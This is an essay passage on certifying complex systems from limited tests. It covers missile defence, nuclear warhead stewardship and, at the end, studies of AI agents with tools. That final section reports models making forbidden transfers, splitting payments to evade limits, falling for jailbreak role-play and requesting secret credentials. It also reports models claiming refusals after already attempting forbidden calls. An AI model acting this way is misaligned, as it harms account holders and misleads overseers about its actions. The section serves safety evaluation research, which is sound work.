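The success rate computed from this table depends heavily on the starting date. It is 60 per cent since 1999, and all four attempts since 2014 have succeeded. After the 2017 test, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Expert* (2017) gave 40 per cent since 2004, apparently by starting with the two silo failures and scoring the 2006 hit as a miss. Twelve hits in twenty tests are compatible with a true rate from about 36 to 81 per cent. Even that range is valid only if all twenty tests were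 of the same system, and the MDA kept changing the rocket, the kill vehicle, the radars and the software.

Commanders would improve their odds by firing several interceptors at each missile. If each interceptor hits 60 per cent of the time and the misses are independent, four will stop the missile 97 per cent of the time. The test record gives reason to doubt that the misses are independent. Both intercept attempts in 2010 failed with a new version of the kill vehicle, which the MDA had already begun putting into silos. *Lather, Rinse, Repeat* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2013) quotes DOT&E as reporting two years after those failures that GMD's capability had not grown, because engineers were still correcting the same design. Four interceptors that share a design flaw may all miss. Firing four at each missile would also use up the 44 interceptors that the United States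 had in silos by late 2017 on just eleven missiles, even without decoys.

The first test that DOT&E describes as operational came in March 2019, more than fourteen years after the first interceptors went into their silos. The system fired two interceptors, with different versions of the rocket and kill vehicle, at one target representing an intercontinental missile. Satellites, a forward-based radar and a large radar at sea tracked the target. The leading interceptor hit it, and the trailing one hit another object that the system had selected under its firing rules. DOT&E's *FY19 Ballistic Missile Defense Systems* concludes that GMD can defend the country against a small number of long-range missiles with simple countermeasures if all the sensors and control systems are used.

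Until then, DOT&E's judgement had changed slowly. From 2009 to 2011 it repeated the same sentence each year, crediting GMD with "a limited capability against a simple threat". The 2019 wording omits "limited", but its scope is still narrow. "Small number" and "simple countermeasures" describe the limits of what testers have tried, and an enemy who reads the public reports can plan an attack that exceeds them.

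### Simulation and accreditation

Four years and nine months passed between the 2019 test and the next intercept attempt, in December 2023. Flight tests need target missiles, instrument ships, clear ranges and military units that aren't needed more urgently elsewhere. To make up for the scarcity of flight tests, engineers build computer models of each radar, interceptor and enemy missile, then simulate attacks that no range could stage. According to the Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2018), the purpose of flight tests is to supply data to anchor the models, which are then used to verify the system's performance.

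To anchor a model, engineers first use it to predict what the radar will detect in a flight test and where the kill vehicle will strike. After the flight, they correct the model until it matches the recorded results. They can then simulate different angles, weather or numbers of missiles. Each variation takes the model further from the flights that anchored it, and nobody can tell from the model alone where its predictions stop being accurate.

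Accreditation is an official decision that a model is good enough for a stated use. It is independent when the operational testers make that decision instead of the people who built the system. The operational testers first accredited several models for GMD in 2019. In November 2023, however, the US Army evaluated a new radar in a three-day simulated air battle with unaccredited models. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, its chapter for the 2024 fiscal year, rejects the trial as an assessment because nobody could be sure that the results represented reality.

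DOT&E reported in the same chapter that testers had accredited more than 90 per cent of the models of radars and weapons used in ground tests. The gaps were in models of newer enemy missiles and of the debris that an intercept creates. Debris matters because a second interceptor must find its warhead among the fragments left by the first. Parnas feared a similar problem for neighbouring battle stations. To check a debris model, testers must hit a target carrying a realistic payload and measure the fragments, which is why DOT&E asks for accredited models and realistic targets together. Better models therefore need better flight tests, but the MDA often designs flights to demonstrate one new feature.

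Having accredited models of the parts does not provide an accredited model of the whole. In 2000 DOT&E asked for a fully validated end-to-end simulation of an engagement, but the MDA replied that it had a range of tools and did not need a simulation developed that far. The agency later began a digital simulation of the entire missile defence system, then withdrew the funding in fiscal year 2024. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* for fiscal year 2025, published in March 2026, reports that the simulation remained unfunded and repeats that DOT&E cannot fully assess the system without such a tool.

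The 2025 verdict on GMD is the same as in 2019, and the main problems listed are the same as in 2024. No GMD interceptor flew in 2025. In June a new radar in Alaska tracked a target representing an intercontinental missile and passed the data to GMD, which simulated the intercept. DOT&E rejected the MDA's test plan in December 2024 because the plan lacked flight-test resources. Funding for a replacement instrument ship has since removed one of DOT&E's main objections. No one has rigorously tested the whole system against a cyber-attack under realistic conditions. The MDA found many integration problems in a rehearsal before its latest series of ground tests, which is some evidence that joining the parts still reveals faults after two decades.

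### The case for fielding early

Supporters of the 2004 decision argue that the country previously had no defence at all against a long-range missile. If North Korea had fired one, an interceptor with an even chance of working would have been worth having. In the formula for further testing, the cost C of waiting included every month without protection. Fielding also improved the tests. The MDA used the silos, radars and launch sites built for service in the 2006 intercept, which it could not have staged with the old range alone.

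They also say the system has improved since it was fielded. Air University's *Defense Department Successfully Intercepts Missile in Test* quotes Vice Admiral Jim Syring, then the MDA's director, calling the 2017 intercept "an incredible accomplishment". The 2023 flight demonstrated a rocket that can fly with two or three stages, which lets commanders engage missiles over a wider range of distances. Peters (2026) argues in a Heritage Foundation essay, *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*, that combat in the Middle East and Ukraine has shown American missile defence to be second to none.

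There is real evidence from combat, but it concerns weapons other than GMD. DOT&E credits two destroyers with successful engagements of Iranian missiles in April 2024, and the MDA has used data from such battles to correct software and plan tests. Earlier claims of success are more doubtful. NTI's *Global Missile Defense Race* found no unambiguous combat intercept of a ballistic missile in the cases it compiled. GMD has never been fired at an enemy, so the MDA has no combat data from it for correcting software or planning tests.

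Improvement was also slower than supporters had hoped. The Congressional Research Service's *Kinetic Energy Kill for Ballistic Missile Defense* found no conclusive sign that results improved with experience over more than twenty years of national missile defence tests, though the report predates the recent run of hits. A programme to redesign the kill vehicle ended in 2019 with its technical problems unsolved.

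On balance, the decision to field GMD was defensible as modest insurance, which is how Rumsfeld described it. The decision becomes hard to defend when leaders rely on the system for more. NTI quotes a senior member of the Joint Chiefs of Staff who claimed "100 percent confidence" in the defence against North Korea. Twenty attempts could not support that claim, whatever their results, and a president who believed it might take risks in a crisis that the interceptors could not protect against.

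### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 torpedo, an older American weapon, shows the danger of relying on a system that has not been tested as a whole. US submarines entered the Second World War with this torpedo, which had a secret magnetic exploder meant to detonate beneath a ship's keel. Torpedoes were expensive, and the Navy had never fired the finished weapon with a live warhead at a realistic target. In peacetime practice, it fired torpedoes with lighter, water-filled heads.

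Captains soon reported torpedoes that missed, exploded early or struck without exploding. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance largely blamed the crews. In June 1942 officers in Australia fired torpedoes through a fishing net and found that they ran about eleven feet too deep. Correcting the depth revealed that the magnetic exploder often fired too soon, and the Pacific Fleet ordered its submarines to disable it in June 1943. Disabling it revealed that the contact exploder's firing pin jammed in square hits. Engineers proved this by dropping warheads from a crane onto steel plates, and the submarines had a dependable torpedo by late 1943.

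Each fault had hidden the next, so finding all three would have taken a short series of live firings, with a repair after each failure. That series eventually took place in combat, over nearly two years of wasted attacks, but a defence against nuclear missiles would have to work in its first battle.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against missiles of every kind from any adversary, later named Golden Dome. It revives much of SDI, including interceptors in orbit. The Congressional Budget Office has estimated that a system that fulfils the whole order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years, while the programme's own estimate is $185 billion over ten.

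The first public details describe a more limited plan. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports a speech of 17 September by General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme. A first stage, due by 2028, will join existing systems to defend against small attacks by rogue states and surprise strikes on the country's leaders. A second, due by 2035, will add new technology. The parts of the first stage are already in service, but joining them in a new combination can cause interaction faults.

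Golden Dome's testers have started with command software and new links between sensors and weapons. These were the focus of two trials in 2026, one of them at White Sands in New Mexico in June, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Guetlein's deputy promised larger tests within a year, if Congress pays for them. The Senate majority leader has since indicated that a large part of the requested money is unlikely to arrive.

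The order of events for the orbital interceptors is better than it was in 2004. ExecutiveGov's *Gen. Guetlein* (2026) describes four stages through which twelve companies are competing: testing components on the ground, building hardware that can go into space, proving it there, and proving it as part of the wider system. Guetlein has said he will decide on production only after the fourth stage. All twelve companies have passed the component stage, though they did not all have to demonstrate the same things. According to ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*, flights begin in 2027, a final test against a missile in flight should follow in 2029, and purchases are possible from 2030.

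The plan is less cautious about the system as a whole. Avaz's *Tramp za tri godine želi testirati protivraketni sistem Zlatna kupola*, a Bosnian newspaper report, cites Pentagon officials as saying that the MDA intends to hold the first flight test combining Golden Dome's sensors and interceptors in late 2028. The first stage is due to be complete that year, so a serious fault would leave little time for repairs. In the same report, Guetlein says he believes that engineers have proved every element of the physics of space-based interception, and that the open questions are cost and scale. Parnas's objection also concerned scale. One intercept in 2029 could show that the chain works once, against a missile whose launch the defenders had arranged. The programme will have to rely on simulation to test the system against a raid by many missiles, and as of March 2026 the simulation of the whole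 system had no funding.

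## Nuclear weapons certified without explosive tests

The laboratories that look after American nuclear warheads can check their simulations against records of more than a thousand nuclear explosions, whereas the simulations behind American missile defence draw on about twenty intercept attempts. The last nuclear test took place on 23 September 1992, and the United States has kept a moratorium on explosive tests ever since. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise*, Congress and the executive branch shifted the weapons programme from designing new warheads to refurbishing old ones and looking for better ways to assess them without explosions.

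Every warhead type in the arsenal descends from designs that engineers exploded before the moratorium. Since then, the warheads have spent decades in storage and had some parts replaced, and nobody has exploded one in its present state. The government has to decide whether these changes matter.

Each year, the directors of Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories responsible for US warheads, must write to the energy secretary. According to the National Academies, which advise the government on science, each director assesses whether the weapons are safe, reliable and effective, and whether explosive testing needs to resume. In May 2026 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, told the Senate that the laboratories and the commander of US nuclear forces had again certified the stockpile, according to a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, *US still has no technical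 need for explosive nuclear testing*.

### The chain of evidence

A modern warhead works in two stages. Conventional explosives compress a plutonium core, called the pit, until a chain reaction starts. The energy from this first stage, the primary, then compresses and ignites the secondary, which in large bombs supplies most of the energy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report* notes that if the primary releases too little energy, the secondary fails completely. A modest shortfall in the primary can therefore eliminate nearly all of the weapon's explosive energy.

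Engineers can fully test the control systems and electronics, so the difficulty lies in the nuclear parts. The laboratories approach those from several directions:

| Evidence | What the laboratories do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of non-nuclear parts | Fire detonators, run the electronics, and take sample warheads apart to look for damage | The nuclear explosion |
| Implosion experiments | Compress a mock-up with another metal in place of plutonium, and X-ray it | The behaviour of real plutonium |
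| Subcritical experiments | Shock real plutonium with explosive, without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction | The chain reaction and everything after it |
| Flight tests | Launch a missile or drop a bomb with instruments in place of nuclear material | Any nuclear reaction |
| Simulation | Calculate the explosion from the first detonation onwards | Physics that the codes omit or approximate |
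| Archive of explosive tests | Compare the codes with past measurements | Ageing, and changes made since 1992 |

Flight tests come closest to normal use, because a military crew can launch a real missile on a real trajectory. The missile carries an inert warhead, which engineers call a joint test assembly, so the test reproduces flight conditions but not the nuclear explosion. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reports that the 2027 budget request includes more money to design these assemblies.

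Only simulation connects the experiments on parts to a full explosion, so certification depends heavily on how well the codes can be checked against the archive of past tests. In a letter to the government, the National Academies (2009) describe how the laboratories do this. During a test, instruments recorded the radiation from the explosion as traces on oscilloscopes and film, and chemists analysed the debris. Scientists now use the code to calculate the explosion and then what the old cables, sensors and oscilloscopes would have recorded. They compare this simulated trace with the real one, so that flaws in the instruments are not mistaken for flaws in the code. This work has exposed errors in the old data, in earlier analyses and in the codes. The laboratories use the results to build a reference model of each warhead type, to investigate defects that inspectors find, and to certify refurbished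 warheads.

### Margins and uncertainties

Since 2001 the laboratories have organised this evidence with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. GAO reported in 2006 that the responsible agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), had endorsed it as its principal method. Designers break the explosion into steps, called gates, each of which must go well enough for the next to work. The margin, M, at a gate is the difference between the expected performance and the minimum that works. Designers divide M by U, the total uncertainty in both values. A ratio well above 1 is grounds for confidence, and a ratio near 1 calls for a closer look.

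The National Academies illustrate the method with a detonator. Suppose experiments show that it needs 100 volts to fire, give or take 5, and engineers build a circuit that delivers 150 volts, give or take 10. The margin is 50 volts, the uncertainty is 15, and M/U is 3.3. Engineers don't have to know either voltage exactly, because the circuit delivers much more than the detonator needs.

Certification is harder when the margin and uncertainty change over time. In an invented example, a secondary needs 100 units of energy from the primary, give or take 10, and the laboratory calculates that the primary's lowest normal output is 160 units, give or take 15. The margin is 60 and the uncertainty is 25, a ratio of 2.4. Suppose ageing reduces the output by one unit a year, and doubts about ageing add half a unit a year to the uncertainty. After twenty years the margin is 40 and the uncertainty is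 35, a ratio of 1.1. Had the uncertainty stayed at 25, the ratio would have been 1.6, so research into how the primary ages can restore some confidence by reducing the uncertainty, without altering the weapon.

The ratio also depends on how the analyst combines uncertainties. Simple addition assumes that both errors are at their worst at once. If the errors are independent, statisticians usually take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 18 instead of 25 and raises the original ratio from 2.4 to 3.3. The analyst must also state how many standard deviations each error figure represents. If 10 and 15 are single standard deviations of bell-shaped distributions, the primary falls short about once in 2,300 tries. If they are two standard deviations, the same primary falls short less than once in ten billion.

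A wide margin also gives some protection if an unstated assumption, such as the still water in the tank example, is wrong, provided that the error affects a measured quantity.

### The 2009 evaluation

In 2006 Congress asked the National Academies to examine the method, and their committee had access to classified material. In *Use of the QMU Methodology*, a chapter of its 2009 evaluation, the committee called the method "a sound and valuable framework" and encouraged the laboratories to use it more. The committee also had several reservations, some serious.

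One concern was that the laboratories did not understand in detail some of the physics in their codes. They represented it with four adjustable numbers, known as knobs, which they set to match past tests. The committee called the knobs the largest gap in scientific understanding of the explosion. A code's match to the tests it was tuned on is limited evidence that it can predict how a different warhead would behave.

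The laboratories also calculated the primary and secondary in separate runs, and a designer had to carry variations in the primary's output into the calculation for the secondary. Boeing's tests of Starliner failed at the joint between two segments, but the warhead designers at least knew which quantity passed from the primary to the secondary. The committee wanted them to explore ways of calculating the whole warhead while varying many inputs at once.

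The committee also warned that a single reliability figure can hide whether warheads would fail separately or all together. If one in ten warheads of some type will fail because of loose manufacturing, aiming two at a target gives a 99 per cent chance that at least one works. But if the warheads are all alike, and there is a one-in-ten chance that some property of a material makes every one of them fail, the chance of success stays at 90 per cent however many are used. Missile-defence interceptors with a shared design flaw pose the same problem, but it is worse for warheads because, without explosive tests, the flaw might stay hidden until a war.

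The committee found that the laboratories' list of gates was incomplete and that the method would still depend on the judgement of experienced designers. Outsiders can't check that judgement because the actual margins are secret, so the public has to rely on what the laboratories and a few reviewers with clearances report.

### Unknown failures, old records and accumulating changes

The laboratories can calculate a margin only for a gate that someone has identified. If a warhead can fail in a way that nobody has thought of, the ratios for the other gates will not reveal it, however large they are. The laboratories cannot fully answer this objection, which applies equally to missing assumptions in a contract. They can reply that the old explosive tests would have exposed most of the ways these designs fail when new. That leaves failures from age or alteration, which develop slowly and often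 leave traces that inspectors can find when they take a warhead apart.

The archive also has gaps. Testers rarely exploded a device close to the point of failure, so there is less direct evidence for the failure threshold, one of the two values that define every margin, than for normal performance. Early tests are more likely to include the failures that would locate a threshold, but their records are less complete. The National Academies found that some designers' notebooks were missing and that some data were kept in individuals' safes. The people who could explain the records were retiring, and the number of chemists who analyse test debris had fallen sharply. Yet younger scientists were working through the old measurements enthusiastically, and the committee thought the laboratories used the archive well.

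In 2007 NNSA officials argued that small changes would build up with each refurbishment and move warheads further from the tested designs. Two years later JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, examined this. It found "no evidence" that changes from ageing and refurbishment had increased the risk to certification, according to its summary as quoted in Lewis (2009), *JASON LEP Study*. JASON also noted that the military had modified its requirements for some warheads to keep them certified. It attributed these modifications to better understanding of how the weapons had always performed, but part of the record of yearly certification still came from changing the requirements.

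Plutonium is the main ageing concern because its radioactive decay slowly damages it. Congress ordered a new study, and JASON completed *Plutonium Aging* (2026) in March. According to the Santa Fe New Mexican's *Plutonium aging in U.S. nuclear arsenal not affecting weapons' performance, study finds* (2026), JASON found that the pits are ageing slowly and that degradation does not call present performance into question. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) takes this as evidence against an urgent need for new pits. The Arms Control Association's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* reports that JASON also encouraged NNSA to keep building its capacity to make pits, in case an ageing problem appears later. Both positions can be right, because the finding concerns only present performance.

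### Refurbished and new designs

The case for certifying a warhead without an explosive test is strongest when engineers leave it alone or restore it with near-copies of its original parts. The case weakens as they change more, which was the central issue in the dispute over the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a programme NNSA proposed to replace existing warheads with designs that would be easier to make and maintain without testing. The warheads on American missiles have thin margins compared with a heavy bomb such as the B83, because designers maximised their power relative to weight and size. The new design, for which NNSA chose Livermore's entry in 2007, would give up some of that efficiency for wider margins.

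The Reliable Replacement Warhead would also have been a design that nobody had exploded. Supporters could point to its margins, but sceptics could reply that the old warheads had a test record. The National Academies' *QMU and the RRW Program* concluded that the laboratories could in principle certify a new design without a test if it was "close" to tested ones and its ratios of margin to uncertainty exceeded about 3. The committee preferred a design that lay between two successful ones to one that lay beyond them. But the laboratories had no agreed measure of closeness, and the committee could not offer one. A change can also widen one margin while narrowing another. For example, adding plutonium makes a primary more powerful but may make a nuclear explosion more likely in an accident.

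The committee also found that Livermore's plan for non-nuclear experiments was minimal and assumed the experiments would succeed, which left little room to investigate unexpected results. Congress refused to fund the warhead for 2008, and it never entered service.

The W87-1, which Livermore is developing for the new Sentinel land-based missile, falls between a refurbishment and a new design. It is a modified version of the existing W87 with newly made pits, the first of which NNSA accepted in 2024. The pits in the old tests came from a Colorado factory that stopped production in 1989, so the laboratories must show that pits made by new workers on new machines behave like those exploded in the old tests. They can inspect the new pits, compare them with old ones and subject samples to shock in subcritical experiments, which makes this a narrower problem than certifying an unfamiliar shape.

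The W93 is a warhead for submarine missiles. NNSA (2023) stated that all its key nuclear components would be based on deployed or previously tested designs and that certifying it would require no nuclear test. NNSA (2024) placed it in a category called warhead acquisition, defined as warheads that meet needs no existing warhead can meet and that require no further explosive testing. This definition assumes that the warheads need no further testing, which certification is supposed to establish. Physics Today's *Take your pick* reports that officials told Congress the W93 would use an existing nuclear package, while many experts have said that a warhead with new nuclear components would need an underground test.

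Even if every component of a warhead descends from a tested one, those earlier components may never have exploded together. Charles Verdon, then a senior NNSA official, made a stronger claim about the W93, saying in Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor* that its design rested on a device already tested at yield in Nevada. If so, the remaining question is how far the W93 departs from that device. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which is designing the nuclear package, describes previously tested components updated with modern manufacturing and advanced materials, and designers must use computer codes to assess each of these changes.

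The pace of such work is rising. Williams (2026), the head of NNSA, told Congress in April that the agency would shift from being solely a scientific stewardship organisation to one focused on producing weapons. GAO has reported that many of the facilities for the science that replaces explosive tests are decades old.

### The dispute over resuming tests

In October 2025 President Trump directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and routinely does so without explosions. Some people took the order to mean explosive tests, and others took it to mean missile flights.

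Officials have since argued mainly about rivals rather than the reliability of American warheads. Tandon (2026), in *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*, reported for AFP that Christopher Yeaw of the State Department had accused China of a secret explosion in June 2020 and said the United States would not remain at "an intolerable disadvantage". China denied the accusation. The Center for Strategic and International Studies found no conclusive evidence in satellite images. The organisation that monitors for nuclear tests detected nothing resembling one, but says it can observe only explosions equivalent to at least 500 tonnes of TNT.

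Reuters' *State Dept* (2026) reports that a month later another State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, told senators that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like. He did not rule out underground explosions. In his May testimony Wright said that the non-explosive tests had shown the weapons to be reliable but that the president might want an explosion for "other reasons". Williams supported him, adding that his agency runs more than a thousand non-explosive tests a year and that the question was also geopolitical. On 30 September NNSA conducted an underground experiment in Nevada using chemical explosive, to improve detection of other countries' low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

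Resuming tests could help the laboratories, because a modern explosion would check the knobs, the new pits and the codes directly. But one or two tests would be too small a sample to reveal much about rare failures, and experts quoted by Losey (2025), in *Experts*, expected other nations to follow and use the chance to catch up. The United States has the largest test archive, so it has the most to lose if every country adds to its own. The officials who say the weapons need no explosive test answer to the administration that ordered a resumption of testing, which makes their testimony on the technical question more persuasive.

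### Hiroshima and the Polaris test

Nobody had ever exploded a bomb of the type that the United States dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, killing tens of thousands of people. It worked like a gun, firing one piece of enriched uranium into another. Its designers had fired the gun with ordinary uranium, measured how close pieces of enriched uranium came to a chain reaction, and dropped inert bombs from aircraft. They had too little enriched uranium to spare for a full test. The plutonium bomb depended on a precise implosion that designers trusted far less, so they exploded one in New Mexico in July 1945.

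The National Academies count the uranium bomb as evidence that designers can certify some new warheads without a test. Its designers had predicted its explosive power only to within a factor of two, which would be unacceptable today. The design succeeded because it was simple and used scarce uranium wastefully. But a crash on the runway might have set off a nuclear explosion, so the crew loaded the gun's propellant only after take-off.

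In May 1962, the submarine *Ethan Allen* fired a Polaris missile with a live warhead across the Pacific, and the warhead exploded near Christmas Island. It was the only time the United States tested a long-range missile through the whole sequence, from submarine launch to nuclear explosion. Some officers had doubted that a warhead would survive the flight, and the test showed that one could. The next year, a treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere.

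Later in the 1960s, engineers found that a mechanical safety device in warheads of that family could jam after storage. By some estimates, more than half of the warheads in one version would have failed, and the laboratories had to rebuild them. The 1962 test had shown that the missile and warhead worked together, but one successful test could not reveal a defect that took years to develop. Opening stored warheads to inspect them was a better way to look for it.

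### What other fields lack

American warhead designers have records of explosive tests of closely related devices, including some that failed. Most other systems in this debate lack such records. Missile defence had never stopped a real attack when it entered service, and the predecessor of the Ariane 5 guidance unit had flown a different trajectory.

Warheads also change slowly, unlike CrowdStrike's rule files. They sit in storage, no user gives them new instructions, and the laboratories can spend years assessing a replacement part.

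The physics of a warhead is extreme, but it does not adapt to anyone's defences or expectations, so a measurement from a 1962 test can still be used to check a calculation made in 2026. By contrast, a missile defence may face decoys designed after its last test, and an AI model will get requests that no simulated deployment contained. The warhead codes still need adjustable parameters, but the designers know which four parts of the explosion these cover and can design new experiments to study them.

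## Experiments on AI agents built from parts that passed

Researchers can run an AI agent hundreds of times, remove its tools or change its instructions, and run it again on the same requests to see what difference the change made. Nobody now does the equivalent with warheads, which would mean exploding one, changing a part and exploding another. Several groups have recently run such experiments on agents to find out whether good test results for an AI model carry over to the agent that a developer builds around it.

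### The parts of an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. The harness turns it into an agent by running it in a loop. The harness combines the developer's instructions, the user's request, saved notes and a description of each available tool into one text and sends it to the model. The model returns prose or a structured request, such as one containing the name of a payment tool, an amount and an account number. The harness checks the request against its permissions, runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop usually ends when the model returns only prose.

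An agent that pays a company's bills might have these parts:

| Part | In the bill-paying agent |
|---|---|
| Model | A general-purpose language model, which chooses each step |
| Instructions | "Pay approved invoices. Never transfer more than $1,000 at once." |
| Memory | Notes from earlier jobs, such as suppliers' account numbers |
| Tools | Programs that read email, look up invoices and make transfers |
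| Permissions | A rule that blocks transfers to accounts missing from an approved list |

The usual safety test sends the model a harmful request as a chat message and checks whether it refuses. This is a component test, because it leaves out everything in the table except the model and perhaps some instructions. It also checks the model's text rather than its actions. A chatbot's bad advice does nothing until somebody follows it, but an agent's request to a payment tool can move money at once. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites a survey of 210 safety benchmarks, the overwhelming majority of which evaluate text.

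### A simulated bank

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested two models that anyone can download, Llama 3.1 70B and the much smaller Mistral 7B. They built a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. Its policy also forbade splitting a larger payment into several smaller ones. Each model received the same 250 requests, 50 in each of five categories, under the same policy in three settings:

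- It had no tools and could only reply in text.
- It had a transfer tool, and the bank recorded forbidden transfers but let them through.
- It had the same tool, and the bank blocked forbidden transfers.

That makes 1,500 runs. The table gives the share of runs with tools in which the model attempted or completed a forbidden transfer. The last column gives the share of text-only runs in which Mistral gave advice that broke the policy.

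| Type of request | Llama, with tools | Mistral, with tools | Mistral, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63% | 0% | None reported |
| Transfer described as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% | None reported |
| Arithmetic needed first | 82% | 57% | 18% |
| Claimed authority to override the rule | 44% | 26% | 2% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% | 18% |

Yu and colleagues write in their abstract that both models complied perfectly in the text-only setting, but only Llama did. Mistral's figure for emergencies was 18 per cent both with and without tools.

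A more serious problem with the comparison is that a model without a transfer tool cannot make a forbidden transfer, so its rate is zero regardless of what it would do with the tool. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not apply to text-only runs, but they still describe a rise from 0 to 85 per cent. Even the chatbot's refusal in their worked example, "I cannot transfer $2,000", would be true of any program with no means of transferring money. A fairer control would have asked the text-only model to write out the transfer order it would submit, and checked the order with the same code.

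They also report that Llama attempted forbidden transfers in 82 per cent of the arithmetic requests but completed them in only 41 per cent, and they conclude that counting only completed harm hides many attempts. The gap probably comes from using the wrong denominator. Their 100 runs must combine 50 in the bank that blocked violations with 50 in the bank that allowed them. If Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 41 of each 50 runs, it made 82 attempts in 100 runs and completed 41, which matches the published figures. But it would then have completed forbidden transfers in 82 per cent of the runs where the bank allowed them.

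Chance may also have affected the results. Yu and colleagues ran each case only once, with the models' randomness set to zero. They say that the model received identical information in both banks, so its first move should have been the same in each. But in their example, an agent asked to move $2,000 made two transfers of $1,000 in the permissive bank and attempted one transfer of $2,000 in the strict bank. Either the banks differed in some unrecorded way or the model's behaviour varied between runs.

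Llama gave no bad advice in 250 text-only runs, but it broke the policy in about 286 of 500 runs with tools. Releasing it in this bank on the basis of the text test would have been a serious mistake. The exact percentages depend on one kind of task, which Yu and colleagues designed to be stressful, and they expect violations to be rarer in routine use.

### Requests that a model refuses in chat

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, made a closer comparison. They wrote harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, with one version for chat and others for an agent with tools, such as one that changes a student's grade. A program checked each tool call for 20 forbidden actions, such as making a trade without an approval number. They then looked only at requests the model had refused in chat:

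share of refusals that failed to carry over = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call) ÷ (requests refused in chat)

This figure is a share of the requests a model refused in chat, so a low refusal rate does not by itself affect it. Llama 3.1 70B refused about 292 of 384 harmful requests in chat, and about 67 of those 292 (23 per cent) led to an unsafe call when it had tools.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of refusals that failed to carry over |
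|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Command R did best partly because it called a tool for only 11 per cent of the harmful requests. Every one of those calls was unsafe.

In this design, the chat requests never mention tools while the agent requests name particular ones, so some of the difference may come from the wording. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the user's request identical and changing only the text that a harness adds, which consists of a role description, instructions for using tools and tool specifications. With that text added, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 58 to 3 per cent. The refusal rate does not measure harmful actions, but the result shows that the harness can change a model's response before any tool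 has run.

Gupta and colleagues also measured a pattern of internal activity that earlier researchers had found accompanies refusal in chat. In four of the five models this pattern was weaker when tools were present, and in all five a weaker pattern predicted unsafe calls. When the researchers restored the pattern to its chat strength, between 13 and 90 per cent of the unsafe calls disappeared, depending on the model. In most of these cases the model made no call at all, rather than a safer one. So the presence of tools partly suppresses the tendency to refuse, as well as giving models new ways to act on tendencies they already had.

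### Tests of frontier models

Cartagena and Teixeira ran a larger test on six frontier models in February 2026. They gave each model simulated tools in six fields, from pharmaceuticals to computer infrastructure, and asked for protected data, mostly using known tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. They ran each case three times, with neutral instructions, instructions to verify that each action was authorised, and instructions that encouraged the model to use its tools freely. The table gives the share of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden call.

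| Model | Neutral | Safety wording | Encouraged to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

Claude's lead comes mostly from using tools less. With neutral instructions, it made no tool call in 74 per cent of runs. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24 per cent of the time. DeepSeek oddly improved when encouraged to use tools, also because it made fewer calls of every kind.

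Unlike Gupta and colleagues, they compared what a model said with what it did in the same run. When encouraged to use tools, GPT-5.2 ended 266 runs with a refusal, but in 211 of those it had already attempted a forbidden call. Anyone who read only its final answers would have thought all 266 runs safe. Some of the 211 cases are less alarming than they sound, since a model might open a record, see that it is confidential and decline to reveal it. The experiment had no text-only runs for comparison, so it cannot show that the tools made the models behave worse.

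One of Claude's failures resembles the mismatched contracts described earlier. Asked to play an "evil confidant" who ignores security rules, the model identified the trick in its written reasoning but still requested four secret credentials, on the grounds that "The tools have their own access controls built in". A guard in the harness blocked the requests in that run. Other runs had no guard, so a model acting on the same assumption would have obtained the credentials. If a developer leaves out the guard because the model is well behaved, while the model relies on the harness to block improper requests, neither protects the credentials.

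All 17,496 planned runs cost about $120 in fees. The cost of another test, C in the formula for deciding whether to run it, is therefore tiny compared with that of testing Hubble or a missile defence system, at least when the tools are simulated.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two tests that cover different amounts of an agent's task. One puts the model at a fixed moment, with the earlier steps already written, and records whether it takes the harmful next step. In the other, a second model steers the whole interaction and a third judges the result. The Beam model complied with harm in none of the fixed cases but in 14.5 per cent of the full interactions. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the rates were 0.9 and 47 per cent. Length alone does not explain the difference, because an interaction that adapts to the model is also a harder test. Still, like the short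 orbits of STEP Mission 1, the fixed cases missed nearly all the harmful compliance found in the full interactions.

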